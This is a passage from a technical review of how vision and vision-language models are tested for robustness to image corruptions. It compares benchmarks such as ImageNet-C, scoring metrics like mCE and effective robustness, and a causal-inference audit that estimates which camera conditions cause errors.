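| Fog | 13.9, 12.9, 12.3, 12.2, 11.8 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.34, 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.5, 24.3, 22.9, 21.9, 20.8 | 0.17, 0.32, 0.40, 0.46, 0.54 |
| Saturation | 22.9, 20.8, 22.9, 15.5, 12.7 | 0.11, 0.19, 0.08, 0.26, 0.34 |
| Elastic | 14.4, 12.8, 18.7, 18.6, 18.2 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.21, 0.33, 0.40 |

The mildest fog is far worse than the strongest Gaussian blur by PSNR but far milder by LPIPS. A higher severity level doesn't always mean a stronger corruption, since elastic distortion is strongest at level 2 by both measures. The saturation scale dips at level 3 because yamle's code removes colour at the first two levels and adds it at the other three.

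The same name can also refer to different operations. Becker and colleagues built the COCO-Degradation benchmark from 19 functions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality and 16 that imitate camera and system failures. The first two groups both include "Gaussian blur", but with different strengths. A level 3 corruption could be barely measurable in one toolkit and severe in another.

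Kar and colleagues tried to align the severity scales by giving their corruptions the same average structural similarity (SSIM) to the clean image as their ImageNet-C counterparts. This makes comparisons between the two benchmarks fairer, but it keeps ImageNet-C's arbitrary severity steps. A tester who wants to compare a result with weather records needs the extinction coefficient or the visibility instead.

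#### Whether the condition occurs

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness using the approximate frequency of each corruption in the world. Their benchmark doesn't estimate those frequencies, and its summary score, the mean corruption error, gives all 15 types equal weight. The corruption functions also run on every photograph, so some of the images show snow falling indoors. Testers who want to predict failures on the road should leave out such images and weight the rest by frequency.

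### Synthetic and real corruptions compared

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They measured each model's mIoU on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 and on real bad weather and darkness from ACDC, then calculated the correlation across models:

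| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and even that researchers need not photograph the real conditions. The average supports the first claim moderately well. The second goes too far, because a correlation reflects the ranking of models, not the size of their losses. If every model lost 5 points in synthetic fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation could still be perfect. Some of the agreement may also come from general quality, since a model that is better on clear images tends to be better on both test sets.

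Synthetic frost was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was. This may be because ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on distance, but nobody has repeated the experiment with depth-based fog. The figure for night is low because the brightness function in yamle's code only lightens images, so it does not simulate darkness.

For blur, the evidence is more favourable. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry". Every method in the study that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs. This supports using ImageNet-C to choose between methods, at least for blur. However, the photographs have no sharp counterparts, so they can't be used to measure how much the blur reduced accuracy.

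Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested whether synthetic corruptions could predict which pictures a model would get wrong when a camera photographed them again. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to the 1,000 pictures behind ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures in the evaluation half that the model classified correctly when clean, and ranked them by the average probability the model assigned to the right label under the synthetic corruptions, lowest first.

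Under mild capture conditions, the first 20% of the ranking contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. A random 20% of pictures would contain about 20% of the failures. Ranking by the model's confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%, so using the corruptions added about nine percentage points in each case. When Wei and colleagues gave pictures the scores of others from the same class, the ranking did only slightly better than chance, so the information in the scores was specific to each picture.

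Under the most extreme print conditions, the original ranking was also close to chance, with a picture that failed ranked as riskier than one that didn't in only about 51% of comparisons. Synthetic tests can therefore help choose which pictures to rephotograph under mild conditions, but they were almost useless for this under the most extreme ones. Some of the hardest photographs may also be unrecognisable to people, and Wei and colleagues had not yet completed a human check of the labels.

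## How corruption robustness is scored, and where models stand

Running a classifier on ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each of 15 corruptions at each of five severities, plus the error rate on clean images. Researchers usually reduce these to one or two scores, and the choice of score can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model f on a corruption c by adding up its error rates E over the five severities s. They divide this by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

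CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

A model's corruption error is its error on one type of corruption divided by AlexNet's error on the same type. The division adjusts for difficulty, since fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

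In their review, Drenkow and colleagues write mCE as a sum of 75 ratios, one for each corruption and severity, so AlexNet would score 75 instead of 100. Taking the ratio at each severity also gives more weight to improvements on mild corruptions. Suppose AlexNet errs on 50% of mildly corrupted images and 90% of severely corrupted ones, while another model errs on 20% and 90%. The original formula adds the errors before dividing, which gives 110 / 140, or 0.79, but the average of the two ratios is 0.70.

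### Relative mCE and the accuracy ratio

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any images. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

The average over corruptions is the relative mCE. In their transfer experiments, Laugros and colleagues used a simpler measure of decline, the ratio of accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on clean ones. In the review by Drenkow and colleagues, 28 classification studies reported plain accuracy, seven reported mCE and two reported this ratio.

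These scores can disagree. In an invented example with two corruptions, the error rates are already averages over severity:

| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Error in noise | 80% | 60% | 52% |
| Error in fog | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| mCE | 100 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 70.8 | 91.3 |
| Corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

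Model 2 has the better mCE, but Model 1 has the better relative mCE and accuracy ratio. Model 2 is the better choice for use because it makes fewer errors in every condition. It does worse on the other two scores only because they compare performance on corrupted images with performance on clean images, where Model 2 is more accurate than Model 1. In the extreme case, a model that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog. Its relative mCE is 0 and its accuracy ratio is 1, which would normally mean perfect robustness.

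The two scores disagree in the same way on real models. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, yet ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent progress in robustness between the two models came from generally better accuracy. Some networks improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 misclassifies slightly more clean images than ResNet-50 (25.6%) but has an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8. The much larger ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

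### Equal weights and the choice of reference

mCE gives every corruption the same weight. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural conditions differ widely in how often they occur and how serious their consequences are. Another invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Share of corrupted images | Error of Model 3 | Error of Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in low light | 70% | 30% | 20% |
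| Motion blur | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Dense fog | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| Average with equal weights | | 30% | 35% |
| Average weighted by share | | 30% | 23% |

Model 3 scores better with equal weights, but Model 4 scores better when the weights match the frequencies. Weighting by frequency makes it easy to overlook that Model 4 fails on most foggy images. If an error in fog did ten times as much harm as any other error, Model 3 would again be the better choice, with an expected harm of 43.5 against Model 4's 50.3 in the same units. The frequencies and the harm from each error both depend on the application, so no fixed set of weights can suit every user.

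The choice of AlexNet as the baseline also affects the weighting. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE is the average error rate. But the baseline can affect whether a method appears to work. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, adversarial training improved average accuracy but worsened mCE, because the baseline was an ordinary model that already made few errors on brightness and fog.

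### Steep drops behind an average

An average can also hide a large drop on one corruption. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports ImageNet-C results for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP's accuracy averaged 25.7% but ranged from 55.0% on images with changed brightness to 13.0% on images with Gaussian noise. TDA, a method that adjusts CLIP while it runs, left the average almost unchanged at 25.8%. But it raised accuracy on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8% and lowered it in Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers.

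Averaging over severities also hides the point at which accuracy starts to fall. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's accuracy dropped noticeably from severity 3 under Gaussian noise and from severity 4 under shot noise. The largest drop came at severity 5, which *SwordBench* leaves out of its main experiments because the corruption often obscures the object. Standard mCE includes severity 5, so it partly measures performance on images in which the object is obscured.

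*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) instead reports several measures of the drop from clean accuracy. It uses 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven changes without severity levels. The worst-case drop is the largest loss in any setting. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, or more than 8 points for a model that starts at 80%. For the lowest severity, the benchmark also reports the largest drop and the share of corruptions that lower accuracy by at most one point.

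These measures show steep drops, but they depend heavily on which settings are included. Adding a harsher corruption can raise the worst-case drop but not lower it. With a small test set, the largest of 133 measured drops is also likely to be too high, because chance errors help determine which setting comes out worst. A severe-failure rate of 20% does not mean that the model fails on 20% of days, because each setting counts equally, however rare it is.

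### Flip probability

For video, engineers also care whether a model's answer is stable. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this on the slowly changing sequences of ImageNet-P. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that get different labels:

FP = [1 / (m(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(xᵢⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

Here i indexes the sequences, j runs from 2 to n, and the indicator 1 equals one if the labels differ and zero otherwise. For noise, they compare each frame with the clean first frame, because the noisy frames have no natural order. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging over types of change gives the mean flip rate.

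When objects slowly changed size, ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or about five times in a sequence of 31 frames. A model that alternates between reading a road sign as "50" and "60" could cause trouble even if most of its labels are right.

A model can be stable without being accurate, since one that labels every frame "60" has a flip probability of zero. Accuracy can also improve while stability worsens. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, improved the VGG-19 network's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its predictions less stable on ImageNet-P.

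### Effective robustness

Relative mCE subtracts a model's own clean error, but this doesn't show how large a drop to expect from a model of that accuracy. In 2020 Taori, Dave and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with a trend line fitted to many standard models. Effective robustness is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

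where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β is a function that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. To fit β, they convert both accuracies to log odds, log(acc / (1 − acc)), and draw a straight line through the standard models.

Two hypothetical models show why accuracy alone is not enough. On changed images, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. If standard models lose 0.5 in log odds, the trend predicts 70.8% for the first model and 84.5% for the second. Effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus this prediction, so it is +4.2 points for the first model and −8.5 for the second, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the changed images.

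Drenkow and colleagues write β × acc₁ instead of β(acc₁), as if β were a fixed multiplier. In this example, a multiplier that is right at 80% accuracy would predict only 79.7% for the model with 90% accuracy, so the model would appear to fall short by 3.7 points instead of 8.5. The difference is largest for models whose accuracy is far from the point where the multiplier fits.

A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy on changed images falls, if its standard accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the changed images after a robustness method minus accuracy before it. (Relative mCE is a different measure.) They found both effects in adversarially trained models on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. The models' average effective robustness was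 +6.7 points, so they did better than their standard accuracy predicted. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 points, so adversarial training made them less accurate on this test.

### Do synthetic scores predict robustness to natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The main groups were 78 models with standard training, 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks, stylised pictures and 38 corruptions. The natural conditions used seven datasets of unmodified images whose labels people had checked.

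Four of these datasets contain new images collected differently from the ImageNet test set. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on them very well. The table gives r² for that fit, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also gives the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on each dataset, from the appendices of *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*:

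| Dataset | Fit from standard accuracy, r² | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that synthetic scores predict natural robustness weakly at best. This is clearly right for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but the correlations for video frames are moderate, and the paper doesn't explain them. Video often contains motion blur and compression, so robustness to corruptions may transfer to new images that are also corrupted. Consistent with this, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust frames by 6.3 points.

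These datasets also test distribution shifts in the sense used here, not rare conditions such as dense fog; a photograph in ImageNetV2 may be clear. The low correlation is therefore a good reason not to treat ImageNet-C as a measure of general robustness, but weak evidence about whether ImageNet-C predicts performance in fog.

Training on larger and more diverse datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, which learned partly from 300 million Google images, reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2, so the amount of data alone can't explain the gains.

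#### What other work confirms and revises

Taori and colleagues note that Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a concurrent study of 40 models. They also report a partial exception for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that train on altered images, gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R without extra data, compared with 29.1 for the best model with extra data. Training on altered images can therefore help with some natural shifts, but not all.

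Later results for real corruptions are more favourable to synthetic tests, notably the correlation of 0.759 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for street scenes. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.24 for ImageNetV2, because it is based on raw scores rather than effective robustness. Nobody has repeated Taori and colleagues' design, which uses a trend line for standard models, on a large set of images with real fog or darkness.

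*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) also raises a doubt about why diverse data help. It points out that large collections of web images already contain blur and compression artefacts. A model trained on them may have learned to handle those particular corruptions, and its high score would then be weak evidence of how well it handles corruptions absent from its training data.

### Large pretrained vision models

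Most vision systems now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many images and reused for different tasks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its seven-billion-parameter foundation model had the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models compared. The comparison is the developers' own and dates from August 2025, so newer models may have surpassed it.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six older models in April 2026: four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2. They used nine changes, such as compression, blur and fog, at strengths chosen to reflect realistic image editing. They measured accuracy for the best model of each family, with CLIP matching images to written class names and DINOv2 using a small classifier trained on labelled images. The figures are percentages of correct answers on ImageNet and on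 Food101, a set of food photographs:

| Condition | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
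| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 |
| Mean of all nine | 63.9 | 84.7 | 85.9 | 89.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe these models as generally not robust, but the table supports a milder conclusion, at least for DINOv2 on ImageNet, which lost only 1.9 points on average. On Food101 it lost 4.8 points, and 9.1 in frost (the paper's text gives 3.3, which doesn't match its own accuracies). Robustness therefore depends on the task as well as the model. The comparison between CLIP and DINOv2 is uneven, since only DINOv2 had a classifier trained on labelled examples of the task.

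Corruption severity matters even more. CLIP averaged 63.9% here but 25.7% in the ImageNet-C results above. Different versions of CLIP may explain part of the gap, but these scores are hard to interpret without knowing the severity.

#### Measuring how far an embedding moves

Liu and colleagues also propose a score that needs no labels, called DivergenceRadius. A foundation model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other software uses for the task. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and all its altered versions. It is 0 if the alterations don't change the embedding and 1 if the embeddings are spread evenly in all directions.

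Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so engineers could use the radius to estimate accuracy loss on unlabelled images after fitting the line on labelled data. A small radius doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the corruptions that move the embeddings most don't always reduce accuracy most. According to the paper, defocus blur moved the embeddings most for both models, but glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy more.

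By this measure, vision transformers were consistently more robust than convolutional networks of similar size with the same kind of training. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. The embeddings of larger CLIP models generally moved more than those of smaller CLIP models, while those of larger DINOv2 models generally moved less.

#### Whether the training data contained the corruptions

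CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and DINOv2 on 142 million images. Datasets this large very probably include blurred and compressed images, and some foggy ones. Li and colleagues therefore find recent models' high scores on older benchmarks hard to interpret.

The LAION-C benchmark uses six new distortions designed to be unlike anything in large web-scraped training sets. The best models now match or beat the best human observers tested on these distortions in the laboratory, whereas people did better than models in earlier studies of this kind. This is good evidence that the models' improvement is not only due to having seen similar corruptions in training, though it covers just six artificial distortions.

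For many users, it isn't a problem if a model handles a corruption well because it saw similar images in training, such as a car's vision model that learned to handle fog from a million foggy pictures. That familiarity matters when a developer uses an ImageNet-C score to predict performance under a new kind of sensor fault, or to claim that a training method produces robustness in general.

### Vision-language models

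Vision-language models answer written questions about images or video. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 of them on multiple-choice questions with 19 corruptions at five severities. These are some of their results, averaged over all corruptions:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
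| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.83 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 53.4% | 0.85 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0% | 51.7% | 0.89 |
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1% | 40.1% | 0.91 |
| Emu3-Chat | 35.2% | 31.1% | 0.88 |

Qwen2.5-VL lost the most accuracy but still gave the most correct answers on corrupted images, as Model 2 did in the example above. Guessing also makes weaker models look more robust. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right, so a model that starts at 35% can lose only about 10 points before it reaches chance.

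These losses are larger than a random set of questions would show, because Sui and colleagues kept only 849 of 4,000 questions, partly by choosing those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models. They state that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. They also tested only models whose internal scores for each option were available, which excludes many commercial systems.

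Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 7.2 percentage points. Corruption made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Some models gained accuracy from mild corruptions, but Sui and colleagues attribute many of the wrong-to-right changes to unstable predictions.

They also score changes in confidence. For each answer, they measure how far the probability of the chosen option is from 1 if the answer is right, or from 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct option 90% on the clean image and 60% on the foggy one. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4, and the Robustness Alignment Score is −0.3, although accuracy has not changed. They subtract an extra penalty if the model becomes more certain while the gap grows. Sui and colleagues warn that the probabilities are not comparable between model families, so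 the score is more useful for studying one model than for ranking several.

Corruption can lower accuracy more on simple questions than on difficult ones. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tested 23 open models on the same questions about clean and corrupted videos. Obstructions on glass lowered accuracy by 27.1 points on basic questions and by 14.0 points on the hardest level. The models were already less accurate on the harder questions with clean videos and so had less accuracy to lose, which means the smaller drop doesn't show that complex reasoning protects a model from corruption.

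Some comparisons use too few images to show which model is more robust. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared a compressed version of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with the 500-million-parameter SmolVLM2. On a standard set of questions about clean images, they scored 55.6% and 47.8%. Erol then blurred 100 images on which both models had been right, and each model's accuracy fell to 97%. Three errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so one model could easily be several times as sensitive to blur as the other.

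## Estimating which imaging conditions cause errors

Scores such as mCE measure accuracy on images with one corruption each. On the road, darkness, blur and noise often occur together, and an engineer has to decide which to deal with first. Changing each factor separately and retesting the model would show how many errors it causes, but nobody can do this with the weather or with images already taken. Causal inference can sometimes estimate these effects from ordinary images, if someone recorded the conditions under which they were taken.

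### The causality-driven audit

Drenkow and colleagues released their audit method in 2024 and published the final version in March 2026. The audit has six steps:

1. List the factors that affect image quality and that someone can record, such as light, exposure time, aperture and ISO.
2. Draw the causal graph of these factors. The audit needs only the arrows, not the equations behind them.
3. Choose a performance measure M. For a classifier, M is usually 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so its average is the accuracy.
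4. For each factor, use the graph to find its adjustment set, the other variables that the analysis must take into account.
5. Fit a statistical model that predicts M from the factor and its adjustment set.
6. Use that model to predict M for every image at two values of the factor, and average the difference.

The result is an estimate of the average causal effect (ACE) of changing factor V from v to v':

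ACE(v → v') = E[M | do(V = v')] − E[M | do(V = v)]

An ACE of −0.05 means accuracy would be 5 percentage points lower if the camera had taken every image at v' instead of v. Drenkow and colleagues call a model robust to a factor if its ACE is close to zero.

The ACE includes indirect effects. If the light fades, the camera exposes for longer, and any errors from the resulting blur count towards the effect of light.

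#### Backdoor adjustment

In an invented example, a camera has taken 1,000 images, and an engineer wants to know whether long exposures cause errors:

| | Short exposure | Long exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 450 images, 96% correct | 50 images, 90% correct |
| Dim light | 100 images, 60% correct | 400 images, 70% correct |

Overall, the model is right on 89.5% of the short exposures and 72.2% of the long ones. This 17-point gap may not all be due to exposure length, because the camera uses long exposures mostly in dim light, where the model does badly anyway.

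Light affects both the exposure and the model's errors. This creates a backdoor path, which is a path in the graph that connects the factor to M and begins with an arrow into the factor (exposure ← light → errors). An adjustment set W is valid if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the factor itself affects. The analyst can then calculate

E[M | do(V = v)] = Σ P(W = w) × E[M | V = v, W = w]

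where the sum runs over all values w. Half of the images are bright and half are dim, so the accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 80% if every exposure were long and 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 78% if every exposure were short. Long exposures therefore raise accuracy by 2 points on average. The calculation for fog at dawn worked the same way, with the time of day as W.

This adjustment set must exclude ISO. A longer exposure lets the camera use a lower ISO, so holding ISO constant would leave out any accuracy the model gains from the lower ISO.

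An effect is identifiable if an analyst can use the graph to calculate it from the recorded variables, without an experiment. The effect of exposure is identifiable here because the engineer knows the light level of every image. When a common cause was not recorded, front-door adjustment sometimes helps, but it requires a recorded variable through which the whole effect passes.

#### The estimator

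A table is enough for two light levels and two exposures. With several continuous factors, most combinations occur only once, so Drenkow and colleagues fit a regression μ̂(w, v) that predicts M from the adjustment variables and the factor. The estimated effect over n images is

ACE estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [μ̂(wᵢ, v') − μ̂(wᵢ, v)]

For each image i, the analyst enters the recorded light level wᵢ into the regression, first with a long exposure and then with a short one, and takes the difference between the two predictions. A single regression that covers both values of the factor is called an "S-learner". Drenkow and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture non-linear interactions. The perception model runs only once on each image, and the extra calculation can run on a laptop.

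### Tests in simulated domains

Drenkow and colleagues checked the estimates on images for which they could also measure the true effects. They generated ten random causal graphs, each with five factors drawn from ten corruption functions, and linked each pair of factors with a probability of one half. For each graph, they applied the corruptions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs in causal order, at severities of 0, 1 or 2.

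They then tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, three classifiers trained without corrupted images. To find a factor's true ACE, they used hard interventions to set its severity to 0 in one version of the dataset and 1 in another, then measured the difference in accuracy between the two.

The estimates were off by 0.76 points on average for ResNet-50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNeXt-B. The largest error was 2.9 points, for Gaussian noise that lowered ConvNeXt-B's score by 12.9 points in one domain. In another domain, brightness had almost no effect on ResNet-50, but the audit's estimate was a loss of 1.7 points. Errors of this size hardly matter for the main causes of failure, but they can change the ranking of the minor ones.

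Drenkow and colleagues say that one severity step lowers performance by about 5 points on average, but the 150 true effects, one for each combination of factor, domain and classifier, average about 7.6. Contrast had the largest effect, lowering performance by 27.2 points for ResNet-50 in one domain and by 28.9 for ConvNeXt-B in another.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can have different weaknesses. In one domain, ConvNeXt-B classified 53.4% of the images correctly and Swin-B 55.8%. A step of contrast lowered accuracy by 22.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 17.1 for Swin-B, whereas a step of pixelation lowered it by 2.4 and 8.3 points, respectively. An engineer whose camera often produces pixelated images might reasonably prefer ConvNeXt-B, despite its lower average accuracy.

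#### Corruptions alone and in combination

As with impulse noise, most corruptions did less harm in combination than on their own, but contrast did much more. These are the points of accuracy that ResNet-50 lost to one severity step:

| Corruption | On its own | In the simulated domains |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 14.1 | 23.2 to 28.0 |
| Defocus blur | 19.6 | 7.3 to 18.8 |
| Pixelation | 12.8 | 0.3 to 13.6 |
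| Gaussian blur | 10.6 | −0.2 to 9.8 |

The extra harm from losing contrast may arise partly because noise added afterwards is larger relative to the remaining signal. The loss of contrast may also have made corruptions later in the causal graph more severe, since the average causal effect (ACE) includes such indirect effects. Testing corruptions one at a time can therefore underestimate an effect as well as overestimate it.

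### How much a wrong graph matters

Drenkow and colleagues repeated the audits with deliberately wrong graphs. Deleting up to four arrows raised the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding up to four raised it by at most 0.04 points.

The theory predicts the result for added arrows. An extra arrow may add an unnecessary variable to the adjustment set, but a set that is valid for the graph with extra arrows is also valid for the true graph. Missing arrows are more dangerous because they can lead the analyst to ignore a common cause.

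The small error from missing arrows is weak evidence that missing arrows are harmless in general. A graph with five factors has ten possible arrows, and these graphs had about five on average, so deleting four usually removed most of the adjustment. If the estimates hardly changed even then, the common causes in these domains probably created little bias. In the exposure example, by contrast, deleting the single arrow from light to exposure changes the estimate from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 17. The error was not always small in the simulated domains either. Deleting up to four arrows added 1.6 points to the average error for ConvNeXt-B in one of them.

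The experiment also didn't test reversed arrows in the causal graph. An analyst who believes that ISO determines exposure, when the camera sets ISO after exposure, would adjust for an effect of the factor under study.

Drenkow and colleagues suggest running the audit with several plausible graphs, which takes little extra work once the perception model has processed the images. If the estimates agree, the doubtful arrows probably don't matter much. This check can't detect a variable that is missing from all of the graphs.

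### Models with the same average score

The audit also works for tasks other than classification. Drenkow and colleagues rendered CLEVR scenes with a graph in which light, exposure and aperture influenced one another, and tested the six object-centric models from RobustCLEVR. The graph also included render cycles, a setting of the rendering program that controls how noisy the picture is. The table gives the average mIoU of four of the models and the estimated effect of each factor on it:

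| Model | Average mIoU | Light | Exposure | Aperture | Render cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 57.8 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.49 |
| SPAIR | 57.5 | 3.1 | −0.34 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| IODINE | 42.9 | 2.7 | −0.16 | −0.44 | 0.45 |
| eMORL | 17.6 | −8.9 | 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

GNM and SPAIR have almost the same average score, but the change in light affected GNM four times as much as SPAIR. Drenkow and colleagues conclude that SPAIR is more robust. This is true for light and exposure, but SPAIR was slightly more sensitive to aperture and render cycles. IODINE was less sensitive than either model but scored about 15 points lower, so Drenkow and colleagues recommend reporting the average score together with the effects of the imaging conditions.

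The lighting change that raised GNM's score lowered eMORL's by 8.9 points on the same scenes. These effects are estimates, reported without true effects from re-rendered scenes for comparison.

A similar test on optical flow, which estimates how each pixel moves between video frames, was less useful for choosing a model. The paper's main text says that the methods differed in sensitivity, but the listed effects are nearly identical. A change in aperture raised the error by about 58 pixels for all three methods, while their average error was only 10 to 11 pixels. The size of an ACE depends on which two values the analyst compares, and here at least one of them must have been far from typical. The ACEs of different factors are therefore comparable only if the changes are about equally likely or equally large in some useful sense.

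### Where the audit can fail

An unrecorded common cause, like the condensation on the lens in the fog example, is the most serious problem and can even lead to a harmful repair. If a camera shortens its exposure when the car drives fast and nobody records the speed, short exposures may appear in the audit to cause errors that the speed actually causes. An engineer who then lengthens the exposures will make the blur worse.

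Backdoor adjustment also requires that both values of the factor occur at every relevant value of the adjustment variables. If the camera in the example had never used a long exposure in bright light, the data would contain no evidence about that combination. The random forest would still return a prediction, perhaps based on long exposures in dim light, and the gap would not be visible in the final average. The simulated domains hardly tested this requirement, because five factors with three severities have only 243 combinations, and 50,000 images provide about 200 per combination on average. In real data with continuous factors, many combinations will be absent.

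Finding suitable data is also difficult. Cameras usually store their settings with each image in EXIF tags, but Drenkow and colleagues note that public datasets often lack these tags because of privacy concerns, storage limits or how the images were collected. The same datasets often leave out difficult conditions, and camera settings would not include weather or lens dirt anyway. A company that runs its own fleet could record the settings, weather and lens dirt when it captures the images, which is much easier than reconstructing them later.

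Tests of the audit show that its estimator works in simulated domains, where the factors are complete and the software follows the graph, but not yet that engineers can draw an adequate graph of a real road. The studio photographs in ImageNet-ES could provide a first check on a real camera, because they cover every combination of the chosen settings. A tester could select images so that long exposures occur mostly in dim light, run the audit on them, and compare the estimates with the effects measured in the full set.

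### Parametric robustness sets

The ACE compares two extremes, such as a long exposure in every image and a short exposure in every image. A software update or a move to another climate usually has a smaller effect, making some values more common and others rarer. Thams and colleagues model such changes as limited shifts, illustrated earlier with the odds of fog, and their method searches for the most damaging shift.

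#### Defining a plausible shift

The analyst first chooses which causal mechanisms may change. For a factor W with two values, such as short (0) and long (1) exposure, the mechanism is the probability of W given its parents Z:

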